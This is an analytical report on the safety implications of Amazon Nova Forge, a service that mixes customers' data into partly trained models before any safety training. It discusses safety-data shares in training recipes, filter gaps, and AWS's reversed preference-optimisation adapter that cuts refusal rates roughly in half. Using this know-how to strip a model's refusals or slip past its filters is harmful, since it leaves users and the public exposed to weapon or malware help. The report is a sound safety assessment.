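# Mixing customers' proprietary data into frontier model pretraining: the safety implications

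## How models are trained in stages and where a customer's data can enter

A large language model is a neural network that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word. The company that builds the model, called its provider, usually does all of the initial training on data it chooses, and a business that wants the model to know its field then adapts the finished model. Since December 2025, some providers have also sold businesses access to partly trained models. The customer mixes its private material (case files, engineering reports, source code) with training data from the provider and continues the training on that mixture. Amazon's Nova Forge was the first broad commercial offer of this kind.

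Mixing customers' data into pretraining raises a safety problem because providers train a model to refuse dangerous requests only at the end. A customer who adds data before then gets a model that has not had this training, and any refusal training that comes later will be applied to a model that has already learned from the customer's data.

### From raw text to assistant

The first and longest stage is pretraining. A network's behaviour depends on its weights, which are adjustable numbers, often billions of them. Training software feeds the network a passage, compares its prediction for the next token (a word or piece of a word) with the token that actually follows, and adjusts the weights to make the correct token slightly more probable. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. The resulting model predicts text but is not yet an assistant. Given a question, it may answer or continue with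 more questions, since web pages contain both patterns.

Mid-training continues the same exercise on selected data, usually with smaller updates. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (Mo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a shift from broad, noisy web text towards curated or synthetic material heavy in code, mathematics and reasoning, often combined with practice on longer documents. The size of mid-training relative to the first stage varies a good deal. Qwen3, a Chinese model family, was trained on 30 trillion tokens, then 5 trillion of higher quality, then hundreds of billions for long documents. The developers of OLMo 2 used about 5 trillion tokens of mostly web text, then gave the smaller version three separate mid-training runs of 50 billion tokens each and averaged the results. Mid-training suits a customer because the customer's data can make up a much larger share of it. Ten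 billion tokens of company documents would equal 0.2% of OLMo 2's first stage, but a fifth of one of its mid-training runs.

Post-training turns the predictor into an assistant. The provider trains it on examples of good answers, then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model tries answers and training reinforces those that score well. Safety training happens at this stage, using harmful requests paired with refusals and rewards for behaving as the developer intends. *Supervised Fine-Tuning*, a documentation page from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, lists the training stages for the company's Nova models in order: pretraining at a constant learning rate, a gradual reduction of that rate, training on longer contexts, and finally "instruction-following alignment and safety training".

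Safety training comes last for practical reasons. A model has to learn to answer requests before it can learn much about which ones to refuse. Later training can also overwrite earlier training, so it makes sense to finish with the behaviour developers most want to keep. Some good behaviour probably starts in mid-training, though. Mo and colleagues list question-and-answer data, including some written for alignment, among the common ingredients of that stage, and developers filter its web text for low toxicity.

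The provider can save a copy of the model's weights, called a checkpoint, at any point in training. The final checkpoint is the finished model. Intermediate checkpoints are saved before post-training, and so before any safety training, but a late one already has much of the final model's knowledge.

### Large steps, then small ones

The learning rate scales how far the weights move at each update. In the simplest form, new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope, where the slope measures how the error changes as that weight changes. Large steps make fast progress but keep overshooting the best setting, so a common schedule has a brief warm-up, a long stretch at a constant high rate, and then a steep fall towards zero that lets the weights settle. This final phase is called the ramp-down.

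Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, measured how much placement in this schedule affects the usefulness of specialist data. They trained small models with 150 million parameters (weights) on up to 4 billion tokens, of which only 4 million came from the target field (mathematics, code or instruction-following). One group of models finished general training, including the ramp-down, and then began a new schedule on the target data, as happens when a customer fine-tunes a finished model. A second group followed a single schedule with the target data at the end, when the steps shrink. To match the second group, the first would have needed 9.92 times as much code, 6.37 times as much mathematics, or 2.77 times as much instruction data. Kotha and Liang think this is probably because a single schedule avoids raising the learning rate again and keeps the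 optimiser's running record of recent slopes. They urge developers to release checkpoints from before the ramp-down.

Error falls fastest while the learning rate is being ramped down, and starting from an earlier checkpoint allows the customer's data to be included during that period. The usual claim that a model takes in new knowledge more readily before the ramp-down than after it therefore needs some qualification. Training that starts after the ramp-down must use either tiny steps, which absorb little of the new data, or large ones, which disrupt what the model has already learned. *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024) describes a way to avoid this choice by holding the learning rate constant, ramping down a copy of the model for deployment, and returning to the copy from before the ramp-down when new data arrive.

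The ramp-down may not be the whole explanation. *Knowledge Entropy Decay during Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition* (2024) reports that models late in pretraining have trouble both learning new facts and keeping old ones. The gap in learning between late and early checkpoints was 6.4 percentage points on medical literature from PubMed, compared with 3.4 on general web text. This difference matters because a customer's private records are also likely to be unlike the web. Raising the learning rate made the models learn less and forget more.

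*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) likewise reports that the damage from fine-tuning grows as pretraining goes on. To test whether the ramp-down was a cause, the study continued the pretraining of SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, for 2,000 steps, once with a ramp-down and once without. It tracked "sharpness", roughly how steeply the error climbs when the weights shift a little. Contrary to the study's prediction, the two runs looked much alike. The paper suggests that the test may have been too short and that a substitute data set may have interfered. However, *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) finds a benefit from skipping the ramp-down. Starting early seems to help, but it is still unclear how much of the advantage comes from the learning rate and how much from the length of pretraining. All of these experiments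 used research models rather than a commercial service.

### Forgetting, and what old data do about it

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities or behaviour when a model trains on new data. For example, if a manufacturer trains a model only on maintenance logs, predicting them doesn't require French or courteous conversation, so no error signal corrects the weights behind those skills when the weights drift.

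A toy model with two weights, *a* and *b*, shows why old data help. Both weights start at zero. The model does its old task correctly whenever *a* + *b* = 0, and its new task correctly whenever *a* = 1. Training on the new task alone moves *a* to 1 and leaves *b* at 0, so the sum becomes 1 and the model can no longer do the old task. Setting *a* = 1 and *b* = −1 would satisfy both tasks. If the training data also include some old examples, any drift in the sum produces an error, which pushes *b* down until training reaches that setting. A real network has far more weights and so more room for joint solutions like this one, but where two tasks truly conflict, mixing the data can only produce a compromise.

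Providers reuse earlier training data in their own mid-training. According to Mo and colleagues, Microsoft's Phi-4 had a late stage of 250 billion tokens, 175 billion of which repeated material from earlier stages, and the developers of Zamba, a smaller open model, mixed 60% old data with 40% new. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) describes keeping a curated portion of the pretraining data as essential to a model's general ability.

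Mixing may even help the model learn the new subject. Kotha and Liang found that adding general web text to the fine-tuning stage of their small models made the target data 1.87 times as effective for instruction-following, 1.49 times for mathematics and 1.09 times for code. On versions of Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, the same method raised accuracy by up to 4.5% in web navigation and by 2% on questions in Basque. They had to use public stand-ins for the old data because Meta has not released Llama's pretraining corpus. Training with the original data is therefore part of what a provider can sell, since the provider owns that data and a customer working alone can only approximate it.

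Mixing in old data helps preserve only what those data cover. Web text contains few examples of an assistant declining to help with a weapon, so a mix that preserves general knowledge may not preserve refusals. AWS's *Introducing Amazon Nova Forge* says its data mixing helps to preserve "safety benefits", among other things, but gives no measurements. A model at an intermediate checkpoint has not yet had safety training, so the concern there is whether later safety training will work on a model already trained on the customer's data.

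### Poisoning and backdoors

Data poisoning means placing material in training data to make the model behave in a way its owner does not want. The attacker might be a stranger who edits a web page that a provider later collects, or an employee who can write to the company archive.

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase. Without the trigger the model acts normally, so ordinary testing can easily miss the backdoor.

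### The older ways to use private data

Most companies never train a model. They keep their documents in a searchable store, and software adds the relevant passages to each request. This is called retrieval-augmented generation, and it doesn't change the model's weights or its safety training. A malicious document can still mislead the model when its text is included in a request, but deleting the document from the store removes the problem.

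Fine-tuning goes further by training the finished model on a comparatively small set of the customer's examples, adjusting either all the weights or a small add-on to them. It works well for teaching a format or a task, but when the model lacks knowledge, AWS advises against it and recommends retrieval or continued pretraining (further next-word training on raw text) instead. Because fine-tuning happens after safety training, it can also damage that training.

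*What I learned from companies training their own models* (Lorica, 2026) describes cases where the cheaper methods were not enough. The software company C3 AI has a proprietary programming system that does not appear in public training data. Models using retrieval alone passed 11% of its internal coding tests. With agents and tools, leading models passed about 60%, but each response took around two minutes. Thomson Reuters, the legal and news publisher, began with light fine-tuning, which improved performance on the target tasks but worsened other abilities. It then continued pretraining an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download and retrain, on a mixture of 200 billion tokens, and did its own post-training. The final run cost under $450,000 in computing, but the company's technology chief said the whole two-year effort cost roughly $40 million. These are the companies' own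 figures, but they suggest why companies might buy a managed service with ready-made checkpoints.

OpenAI had offered something similar to a few clients. In November 2023, it launched a programme to build custom versions of GPT-4, with changes at any step of training (SiliconANGLE, 2023). OpenAI asked for "billions of tokens at minimum", according to its *Custom models* page. For the legal-software firm Harvey, it added the equivalent of 10 billion tokens, partly through mid-training, according to OpenAI's *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* (2024). OpenAI is now closing its self-serve fine-tuning service, which will take no new jobs from 6 January 2027. The closure notice does not mention the custom programme, and its status is unclear. Harvey (2025) announced that it was adding models from Anthropic and Google in addition to OpenAI's.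 It also said that seven models now beat the system it had first benchmarked, but did not say whether that system used the custom model.

### Who holds the model, and what to ask

Early training now comes in several arrangements that differ in who controls the resulting model. In hosted training on closed checkpoints, as with Nova Forge, the customer supplies data and settings while the provider keeps the weights on its own machines. In other arrangements, the customer keeps the weights. Mistral, a French developer, sells a service also named Forge for customising open-weight models that customers can run on their own hardware. Several owners can also contribute data to one model, and each may be unable to inspect what the others contributed.

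Four questions apply to each case. Does safety training remain effective, whether it comes before or after training on the customer's data? What can poisoned data do, given that the provider may never screen a private archive? What could an honest customer do with access to a checkpoint, and what could someone do who wants a capable model that has never learned to refuse? Who is responsible for the customised model's behaviour when one company built the original, another chose the data, and possibly neither has seen all the training data?

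## Amazon Nova Forge: the checkpoints on offer and how data is mixed

Amazon launched Nova Forge, its service for customising partly trained Nova models, on 2 December 2025. It started in one region, Northern Virginia, according to the launch announcement, AWS's *Amazon Nova Forge* (2025), and has since expanded to several, according to the user guide, AWS's *Amazon Nova Forge*. Customers train on SageMaker AI, AWS's platform for building models, and can then run the result on Bedrock, its hosting service. Amazon calls the approach "open training" and the resulting models "Novellas". "Open" refers to the choice of starting points, since the weights stay on AWS's systems.

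A year later, AWS's product page *Your Data, Optimized Models for your business at lower costs*, current in December 2026, lists Nova beside Amazon Ergo, a model for software engineering and agent work, and open-weight models such as Gemma, Nemotron and Qwen. Customers can use the same tools and ready-made settings on all of them, and can start from early checkpoints of the open-weight models where those are available. AWS describes blending with Amazon's own training data only for Nova Forge, so that data is the main thing a Forge customer gets that someone retraining Qwen does not.

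SiliconANGLE (2025) named Booking.com, Cosine AI, Nimbus Therapeutics, Nomura Research Institute, OpenBabylon, Sony and Reddit among the early users. AWS now also quotes Siemens and the chipmaker GlobalFoundries. GlobalFoundries trained Nova 2 Lite on its private code in two stages and reports that the resulting model beat Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16 percentage points at writing new code. Reddit is replacing several content-moderation models with one. Nimbus, which designs drugs, used supervised and reinforcement fine-tuning. Cosine and Sony mention reinforcement fine-tuning, and Siemens mentions fine-tuning without saying which kind.

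None of the six customers on AWS's page says that it added data during pretraining or mid-training. GlobalFoundries and Reddit don't specify their methods, so they may have done so. Adding data at these stages is the most novel part of the service, but there is little public evidence that customers use it.

### Which checkpoints come before safety training

AWS offers checkpoints saved after constant-rate pretraining (stage 1), the ramp-down (stage 2), long-context training (stage 3) and post-training (stage 4), which includes the safety training:

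| Model | Checkpoint | Saved after | Has had safety training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nova 1.0 Micro, Lite, Pro | Pre-trained, text | Stage 1 | No |
| Nova 1.0 Micro, Lite, Pro | Mid-trained, text | Stage 3 | No |
| Nova 1.0 Lite, Pro | Mid-trained, text plus other media | Stage 3 | No |
| Nova 1.0 Micro, Lite, Pro | Final | Stage 4 | Yes |
| Nova 2.0 Lite | Pre-trained, text | Stage 2 | No |
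| Nova 2.0 Lite | Mid-trained, text | Stage 3 | No |
| Nova 2.0 Lite | Final | Stage 4 | Yes |

The "No" entries are based on the order of the stages and on AWS's statement that the checkpoints from before its alignment work "have not undergone safety training".

The earliest Nova 1.0 checkpoint comes before the learning rate is ramped down, so a customer's data can be present while the rate falls, the placement that worked best in Kotha and Liang's small models. The earliest Nova 2.0 checkpoint comes after the ramp-down, so a customer with a lot of text has to raise the rate again. AWS's tuning guide, *The art and science of hyperparameter optimization on Amazon Nova Forge*, suggests using a rate of about 0.0001 for large datasets on a pre-trained checkpoint, then lowering it to about 0.000001 before any fine-tuning. On Nova 2.0 that amounts to a second ramp-down. AWS's marketing describes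 the pre-trained checkpoint as the point where the model is "at its peak for learning new domains", which fits Nova 1.0 better than Nova 2.0.

AWS matches the method to the amount of data:

| Customer's data | Amount | Method | Starting point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw text such as documents, logs and code | 1 trillion tokens or more | Continued pretraining | End of the constant-rate stage |
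| Raw text | 100 billion tokens or more | Mid-training | End of the constant-rate stage |
| Less raw text, or written-out reasoning | 1 billion tokens or more | Mid-training | "Nova base model" |
| Questions paired with good answers | 1,000 examples or more | Supervised fine-tuning | "Nova base model" |

Very few companies own a trillion tokens of data. Thomson Reuters' mixture of 200 billion tokens would fall in the second row. The thresholds can't be strict, though, because AWS's *Preparing data for CPT on Amazon Nova 2* recommends only tens of billions of tokens for continued pretraining (CPT).

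It is unclear whether "Nova base model" in the last two rows means a model with safety training or one without it. AWS labels the final checkpoint "base model" in a sample recipe, but its product page contrasts a "base checkpoint" with the instruction-tuned model.

The tuning guide is clearer about continued pretraining. AWS recommends pre-trained checkpoints for more than 100 billion tokens, mid-trained ones for medium-sized datasets, and post-trained ones for smaller datasets where keeping the model's alignment matters more than learning as much as possible from the data. AWS therefore directs the customers with the most data, whose training will change the weights most, to models that have had no safety training. This is sound engineering, since a long run would probably undo much of stage 4 anyway, but it makes the safety of these customers' models depend entirely on what is done after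 training on their data.

### How a recipe sets the mix

A recipe is a settings file for a SageMaker training job. The customer enters the starting checkpoint and the location of its own data, then picks one of Amazon's data catalogues, either for text or for text combined with images and video. Next, the customer sets the percentage of the whole mix that will come from its own data and divides the remainder among Amazon's categories, such as "code", "chat" and "planning". The percentages for these categories must add up to 100.

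The category percentages apply only to Amazon's part, so they overstate each category's place in the mix. The share of the whole is

share of whole mix = (1 − customer's share) × category's share of Amazon's part.

In an example from AWS, the customer's data makes up 25% of the training data. Five categories of Amazon data each make up 20% of the rest, or 15% of the total.

The safety category is "rai", short for responsible AI, which AWS describes as cases about ethical principles, safety considerations and responsible deployment. Nova 2.0 adds "reasoning-rai", in which the model works through ethical decisions step by step. In the sample Nova 1.0 text recipe, the customer supplies half the data and "rai" gets 1% of Amazon's half, or 0.5% of the whole. In the Nova 2.0 text recipe, "rai" gets 1% of Amazon's half and "reasoning-rai" gets 0.5%, which together make up 0.75% of the whole. If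 the customer raises its own share to 75% and changes nothing else, that total falls to 0.375%.

| Sample recipe | Customer's share | Safety categories, share of Amazon's part | Safety categories, share of whole |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nova 1.0 text | 50% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Nova 1.0 multimodal | 50% | 3% | 1.5% |
| Nova 2.0 text | 50% | 1.5% | 0.75% |
| Nova 2.0 text, customer's share raised | 75% | 1.5% | 0.375% |
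| Nova 2.0 multimodal | 50% | none listed | none listed |

These are samples from the documentation for supervised fine-tuning, and nobody outside Amazon and its customers knows what mixes companies use. The categories are also an imperfect measure, since Amazon's chat examples may well include some polite refusals. The Nova 2.0 multimodal recipe gives 8% of Amazon's half to a "text" pool drawn from the text-only categories. AWS doesn't specify the proportions within that pool, but if they matched those of the text recipe, safety examples would make up about 0.06% of the whole mix.

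AWS doesn't explain how it arrived at 1%. Amazon may have found that a small share is enough. The largest category in the Nova 2.0 text recipe, at 45% of Amazon's half, trains the model to reason through instructions, which could also help it apply a rule about what to refuse.

A customer can also easily set the share to zero by accident. According to AWS's *sagemaker.train.data_mixing_config*, the reference for its Python software, the recipe's defaults apply if the customer names no categories, but if the customer names any, the software sets the rest to zero. The example in AWS's *Nova Data Mixing* uses 70% customer data and divides the remainder between code (30%) and mathematics (70%). A model trained this way gets 9% code, 21% mathematics and nothing from "rai", so an engineer who copied the example would remove the safety data without opening any safety setting.

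AWS's advice on choosing a mix doesn't do much to prevent this. AWS suggests short trial runs with 10%, 25%, 50% and 75% Amazon data, using categories that suit the customer's purpose, and keeping the mix with the best combination of task performance and general performance. The one category it says to always include in fine-tuning is the one for reasoning through instructions. A customer who followed these steps carefully would have no reason to notice that "rai" was missing, unless it also ran AWS's separate safety tests.

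### The missing recipes for continued pretraining

All of these figures come from supervised fine-tuning. Continued pretraining is closer to mixing private data into pretraining, but the amount of safety data Amazon adds at that stage is much harder to establish.

AWS has published some details of how training works. The customer supplies plain text, and AWS suggests packing several short documents into each training passage to avoid wasting compute on padding. Its tuning guide recommends 2 to 20 million tokens per update and no more than one pass through the data, because repetition makes the model memorise text and lose general ability. For jobs that use data mixing, AWS advises running a trial of two updates first to confirm that the cluster can access Amazon's datasets.

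The proportions for continued pretraining are harder to establish. According to AWS's *Amazon Nova recipes*, a public code repository holds the ordinary continued-pretraining recipes, but customers must set up access to Forge before they can get its specialised ones. The worked example in AWS's *CPT Training on HyperPod* has no mixing settings. Another sample, in the fine-tuning documentation, uses categories that look like pretraining subjects (legal, health and medicine, entertainment, longform text) and has no "rai" entry. However, AWS presents it as a fine-tuning recipe, so it is weak evidence about continued-pretraining recipes.

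AWS tells customers to use the "rai" data to align their models "during continued pre-training", which implies the category is available for that purpose. AWS hasn't disclosed whether the restricted recipes include it by default, or in what proportion.

### When the customer's run replaces Amazon's post-training

The choice of checkpoint matters more than the percentages in the data mix. For customers who have only labelled examples to train on and care only about their own task, AWS recommends fine-tuning the final checkpoint without Amazon's data. If they also want good general performance, it recommends starting from a pre-trained or mid-trained checkpoint, "not FINAL", and mixing in Amazon's data. AWS says the two sets of data are integrated better when training starts from an intermediate checkpoint.

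In the second case, the customer's model never goes through Amazon's stage 4, so the customer's fine-tuning run must turn a text predictor into an assistant and teach it what to refuse, as well as train it for the customer's own task. Amazon's half of the mix helps, because it comes from the datasets Amazon used to fine-tune Nova. But the customer gets a sample of those datasets in proportions it chooses, and fine-tuning on them is only part of what post-training usually involves.

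The sample Nova 2.0 recipe runs for 100 updates of 32 examples each, or 3,200 examples. If it uses the sample text mix and the percentages are shares of examples, about 24 of those come from the two safety categories. AWS used 312 updates of the same size in most of its published tuning experiments, and a run that long with the sample mix would include about 75 safety examples. A serious customer may well train for longer. The sample recipe also starts from the final checkpoint, where two dozen safety examples would reinforce training that the model has already had. If the customer changed only the starting point, to an intermediate checkpoint, those would be the only examples labelled as safety data in the model's post-training.

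A customer who instead fine-tunes the final checkpoint as AWS suggests, without mixing, starts with all of Amazon's safety training but adds no data to maintain it.

Customers who begin with continued pretraining face a similar substitution. AWS lays out three steps for them: continued pretraining on raw text, supervised fine-tuning, and reinforcement fine-tuning. It says that customers who continue pretraining from a pre-trained checkpoint must then fine-tune the model, because it has had no instruction training and would otherwise be of little use. None of the three steps is safety training. In the third step, the customer writes the reward function, which might be a physics simulator or a test of whether code runs. Reinforcement then favours whatever scores well, and a simulator can't penalise an answer that the model should have refused to give.

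In its instructions for preparing raw text, AWS summarises research in which mixing instruction examples into continued pretraining gave better generalisation and less forgetting than running the two in sequence. Mixing in safety examples might have similar benefits, but this research concerns knowledge and instruction-following.

### What Amazon has measured

When Forge launched, VentureBeat described it as letting customers add data "without fear that the model will forget its previous training". AWS has published one direct test of that idea, *Building specialized AI without sacrificing intelligence* (March 2026). Its applied science team in China trained models to sort comments from customer reviews into a four-level scheme with 1,420 categories at the lowest level, such as "night vision clarity" for a security camera. The team used 14,511 reviews for training and held back 861 for testing.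 Some categories had far more examples than others, as is normal for real complaints.

The team fine-tuned all the weights of Nova 2 Lite, once on the reviews alone and once on a mix of 75% reviews and 25% Amazon data. For comparison it trained Qwen3-30B, an open-weight model, on the reviews alone. It scored the sorting with F1, which combines how many of the model's labels are right with how many of the right labels it finds. To detect forgetting it used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge with about 14,000 questions. AWS reported these results:

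| Model | Training data | Sorting score (F1) | General knowledge (MMLU) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nova 2 Lite | None | 0.387 | 0.75 |
| Nova 2 Lite | Reviews only | 0.554 | 0.47 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 75% reviews, 25% Amazon data | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-30B | Reviews only | 0.555 | 0.0038 |

Training Nova on a mix that was a quarter Amazon data recovered nearly all of its lost general knowledge, but the model lost about a third of its improvement at sorting. That loss doesn't fit well with AWS's later tuning guide, which says that performance on customers' own tasks typically stays constant as they add Amazon data. A customer who watches the sorting score closely would have a reason to add less Amazon data.

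Lost knowledge alone can't explain Qwen's score of 0.0038, because random guessing on four-option questions would score about 0.25. AWS's example of a failed answer shows that the model had stopped answering the question it was given. Given a mathematics question, it filled in the customer-feedback form, including an entry for the writer's emotion. Some of Nova's fall to 0.47 may have the same cause. If so, Amazon's data restored instruction-following as much as knowledge.

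AWS also didn't train Qwen with any general data mixed in, so the experiment can't show that Amazon's data works better than public data would. AWS tested only one mixing ratio and didn't report which categories made up the 25%. If "rai" was among them, the published numbers couldn't show its effect, because neither test measures whether the model refuses requests.

AWS's tuning guide reports more measurements from the service. On a set of medical reasoning questions, fine-tuning a small add-on to Nova 2 Lite raised accuracy from 57.38% to 63.54%. A second pass through the data lowered it to 61.42%, which AWS attributes to overtraining. AWS checked for side effects with graduate-level science questions, a test of following formatting instructions, and MMLU, but again gave no figures for harmful requests.

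Neither AWS nor any outside group appears to have published a safety measurement of a Forge-trained model, so no public data supports the launch claim about "safety benefits". AWS's service card for Nova 2 Lite documents the standard model's intended behaviour, but AWS warns that not all of the card applies to customised versions.

AWS could run the missing test without much difficulty by repeating the review-sorting experiment with harmful requests added to the evaluation. It could compare mixes with and without "rai", starting from both an intermediate checkpoint and the final one. It would need to report general ability alongside refusals. The damaged Qwen model, for instance, would probably give no useful help with a weapon, but only because it would classify the request as customer feedback rather than refuse it.

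## Amazon Nova Forge: the safeguards around a customised model

Once a customer has trained a Nova model, most of the remaining safeguards lie outside the model. AWS vets customers before they can use Forge, supplies safety examples and tests, filters the model's inputs and outputs, scans for abuse, and keeps some models in storage that doesn't allow downloads. Of these, only the safety examples change how the model behaves.

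### Approval, safety examples and tests

According to AWS's *Nova Forge access and setup*, a customer's account administrator must request access to Forge and wait for the Nova team to approve the subscription. The setup instructions don't give the criteria for approval. Approval can keep out an obviously unsuitable applicant, but it comes before any training, so it can't catch a fault in the resulting model.

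The "rai" examples can teach or reinforce refusals, though the customer decides how many to include, if any. AWS also says it uses "a robust adaptation method" to limit changes to the protections in its base models. It doesn't describe the method or give results for it, and an intermediate checkpoint has few such protections to preserve.

AWS's safety benchmarks test whether a model detects and rejects inappropriate, harmful or incorrect content. Customers run them on the base model and on their customised version, then compare the scores. Customers who started from an intermediate checkpoint should compare against the finished Nova model, not the checkpoint.

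These tests can reveal a broad loss of refusals. They would probably miss a backdoor, and they can't cover every danger in a customer's field, such as bad advice about a pressure valve. AWS makes customers responsible for testing the whole application and deciding whether the results are good enough. Its instructions include no minimum score a model must reach before deployment.

### Filters and abuse detection

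AWS's *Amazon Nova 2 Lite* (2025), the service card for the standard model, describes runtime filters, software that screens the user's prompt before the model answers and screens the answer before the user sees it. AWS applies these filters to Forge models by default. Because the filters are separate from the weights, a customer's training can't weaken them. If a customised model no longer refuses harmful requests and writes instructions for a weapon, the filters may still block the answer.

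The filters have gaps, however. Nova 2 Lite supports more than 200 languages, but AWS intends its guardrails for only 15 of them. A company that trained a model on Swahili documents could make it better at a language the filters weren't designed for. A filter may also fail to recognise a dangerous process described in a company's private jargon or internal codes.

A second system looks for repeated misuse. AWS's *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection* describes classifiers that label prompts and answers by type of harm and level of confidence. AWS uses these labels to find patterns that may violate its terms. It can then ask the customer for an explanation, and can suspend access if the customer doesn't respond or won't comply. If AWS detects apparent child sexual abuse material in an uploaded image, it blocks the request and may report it to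 the authorities.

AWS says only that it "may" run the harm classifiers on Forge models, so customers and the public can't assume that it checks every exchange. No person reads the prompts or answers, and SageMaker doesn't store them. This benefits customers such as hospitals and banks, but if the classifiers miss something, AWS has no text to review.

AWS has stricter arrangements for some other companies' models. *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* states that AWS keeps all traffic for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days, and that people may review anything the classifiers flag. Some eligible customers are exempt from this retention until the end of 2026.

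### Which models customers cannot download

Filters and abuse detection work only while the model runs on AWS, so a customer that could copy the weights to its own machines could run the model without them. AWS's *Restricted Model Packages* describes storage designed to prevent this. AWS holds the model files, and the customer can use the model through authorised services but can't view, export or download it.

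So far, this storage covers only models trained through SageMaker's serverless training with multi-turn reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks that take several steps. It doesn't cover models produced by continued pretraining, mid-training or supervised fine-tuning, the methods that mix a customer's data with Amazon's.

For other training methods, the customer receives a path to a checkpoint in S3, AWS's file-storage service. AWS doesn't specify whether the customer can download the files at that path. It promises on the product page that custom models "stay in your own AWS account", which could be true whether or not the customer can copy the files. The protection that hosting gives most Forge models depends on whether customers can download them.

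### Relaxing the moderation settings

Some businesses need a model that will work with harmful material. AWS's *Teaching models to forget* gives three examples: a security team writing a sample phishing email for staff training, a legal team processing disturbing evidence, and a media company summarising scripts full of strong language. A standard model may refuse all three requests, and rewording them often won't help because the refusals are trained into the model's weights.

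In October 2025, six weeks before Forge launched, AWS began letting approved businesses relax Nova's moderation. AWS's *Amazon Nova now supports the customization of content moderation settings* (2025) tells interested customers to ask their account manager whether they qualify. The settings cover four categories:

- Safety: dangerous activities, weapons and controlled substances.
- Sensitive content: profanity, nudity and bullying.
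- Fairness: bias and cultural considerations.
- Security: cybercrime, malware and other malicious content.

Forge customers can relax the settings for security alone, for the other three categories together, or for all four. This grouping is coarse, so a film studio that only wants its model to handle swearing would also get looser settings for weapons.

Some controls stay on regardless of what the customer chooses. AWS gives protecting children and preserving privacy as examples, but doesn't provide a full list. Customers can relax the category that includes "weapons", so it is unclear whether help with a nerve agent, for example, stays blocked for everyone.

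AWS relaxes the model by training an adapter, a small add-on to the original weights. The method reverses a common technique for teaching refusals, direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. In AWS's version, the refusal is the answer to abandon and a full response is the answer to prefer. With the standard formula for this technique, the training minimises

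loss = −log σ(β × [log(p(response) / p₀(response)) − log(p(refusal) / p₀(refusal))]).

Here p is an answer's probability under the model in training, p₀ is its probability under the original model, β is a constant that sets the strength of the effect, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the full response gains probability relative to the refusal. AWS also tried only pushing the model away from refusals, which made little progress. The reversed method was almost perfect on its training pairs after about 30 steps.

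AWS measured how often Nova 2 Lite refused requests before and after this training:

| Test requests | Refused before | Refused after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety | 86.51% | 32.77% |
| Sensitive content | 79.02% | 33.58% |
| Fairness | 51.84% | 23.83% |
| Security | 91.61% | 45.73% |
| Red-team prompts | 98.10% | 47% |

The model's scores for following instructions, mathematics and coding each fell by less than two percentage points, so a model can evidently lose most of its refusals with little change in its ordinary test scores. But AWS removed these refusals on purpose, so the figures don't measure how many a customer would lose by accident.

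AWS says the relaxed model behaves identically to the original outside the approved categories, but its published results don't test this. Refusals fell in all four categories, and AWS gives no figures for a model relaxed in only one of them or for requests that should always remain blocked. It is also unclear which models customers can relax. The experiment used Nova 2 Lite, but the Forge guide says the settings are available only for the older Nova Lite 1.0 and Pro 1.0, running on Bedrock in the Northern Virginia region.

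For the approved categories, AWS adjusts both the model and the output filters. Changing only the model would be useless if a filter still deleted the output, such as a phishing email. But the customer loses both layers of protection in those categories at once.

Forge customers may give up more than that. AWS recommends that those with relaxed settings use continued pretraining and start from a checkpoint that has had no safety training, because they can customise it "more efficiently". It also suggests adjusting the share of "rai" data to suit. This makes engineering sense, since teaching a model to refuse and then training the refusals away is wasteful. However, the adapter aims to remove refusals only in chosen categories, whereas an intermediate checkpoint has had no refusal training in any category. A security firm that wanted help with malware would get a model that had not learned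 to refuse requests for a poison either. Unless the firm trained it to refuse them, it would rely almost entirely on the remaining filters to block such requests.

### Reddit's moderation model

Reddit's content-moderation model shows why a customer might legitimately need to relax the default moderation. According to AWS's *Responsible use*, Nova version 1 moderates insults, hate symbols, physical violence and discrimination by default, among other things. A Reddit moderator has to examine much the same content. If an input filter blocked a threatening post, the model couldn't read it and flag the threat.

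Rosa Català, an engineer at Reddit, described the project in a talk at AWS's December 2025 conference. Kazuya published an automatic transcript of the talk in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. Reddit first fine-tuned Nova on labelled examples, moving from simple tasks to harder ones. Precision, the share of flagged posts that break the rules, rose by 26 percentage points, and recall, the share of rule-breaking posts that the model finds, rose by 16. Reddit then went back to a pre-trained checkpoint, mixed its own data with Amazon's, and reported missing 25% fewer threats.

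Reddit has therefore used the early-stage mixing that AWS's product page leaves unspecified. The same talk described Nomura Research Institute mixing its data with Amazon's in mid-training, so at least two customers have tried Forge's most novel feature. Better moderation is also a safety benefit, and any assessment of the risks should count it.

Neither Català's talk nor AWS's product page indicates whether Reddit relaxed its moderation settings. Reddit may not need to relax them much. Català said that it mainly wants the model to classify posts and show how uncertain each classification is, so that human reviewers can start with the most important cases. A classifier has to read abuse but rarely has to write any. Loosening the filter on prompts while keeping the one on answers strict would probably be safest, but AWS's settings vary by subject, and the Forge guide doesn't describe separate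 controls for prompts and answers.

### Amazon's safety framework

Amazon published its Frontier Model Safety Framework in February 2025, ten months before it launched Forge. The framework covers three risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive hacking; and the automation of AI research. It sets a threshold of dangerous ability for each. For example, a model would cross the weapons threshold if its interactive, expert-level instruction gave a non-expert more help than public research and tools do, and enough to reliably produce and deploy such a weapon.

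Amazon commits to testing its frontier models before deployment. It first tries to find the most a model can do in each area, then tests whether the safeguards are adequate. If a model reaches a threshold, Amazon won't deploy it without suitable safeguards. It also commits to re-evaluating deployed models before any major update that could meaningfully increase their abilities.

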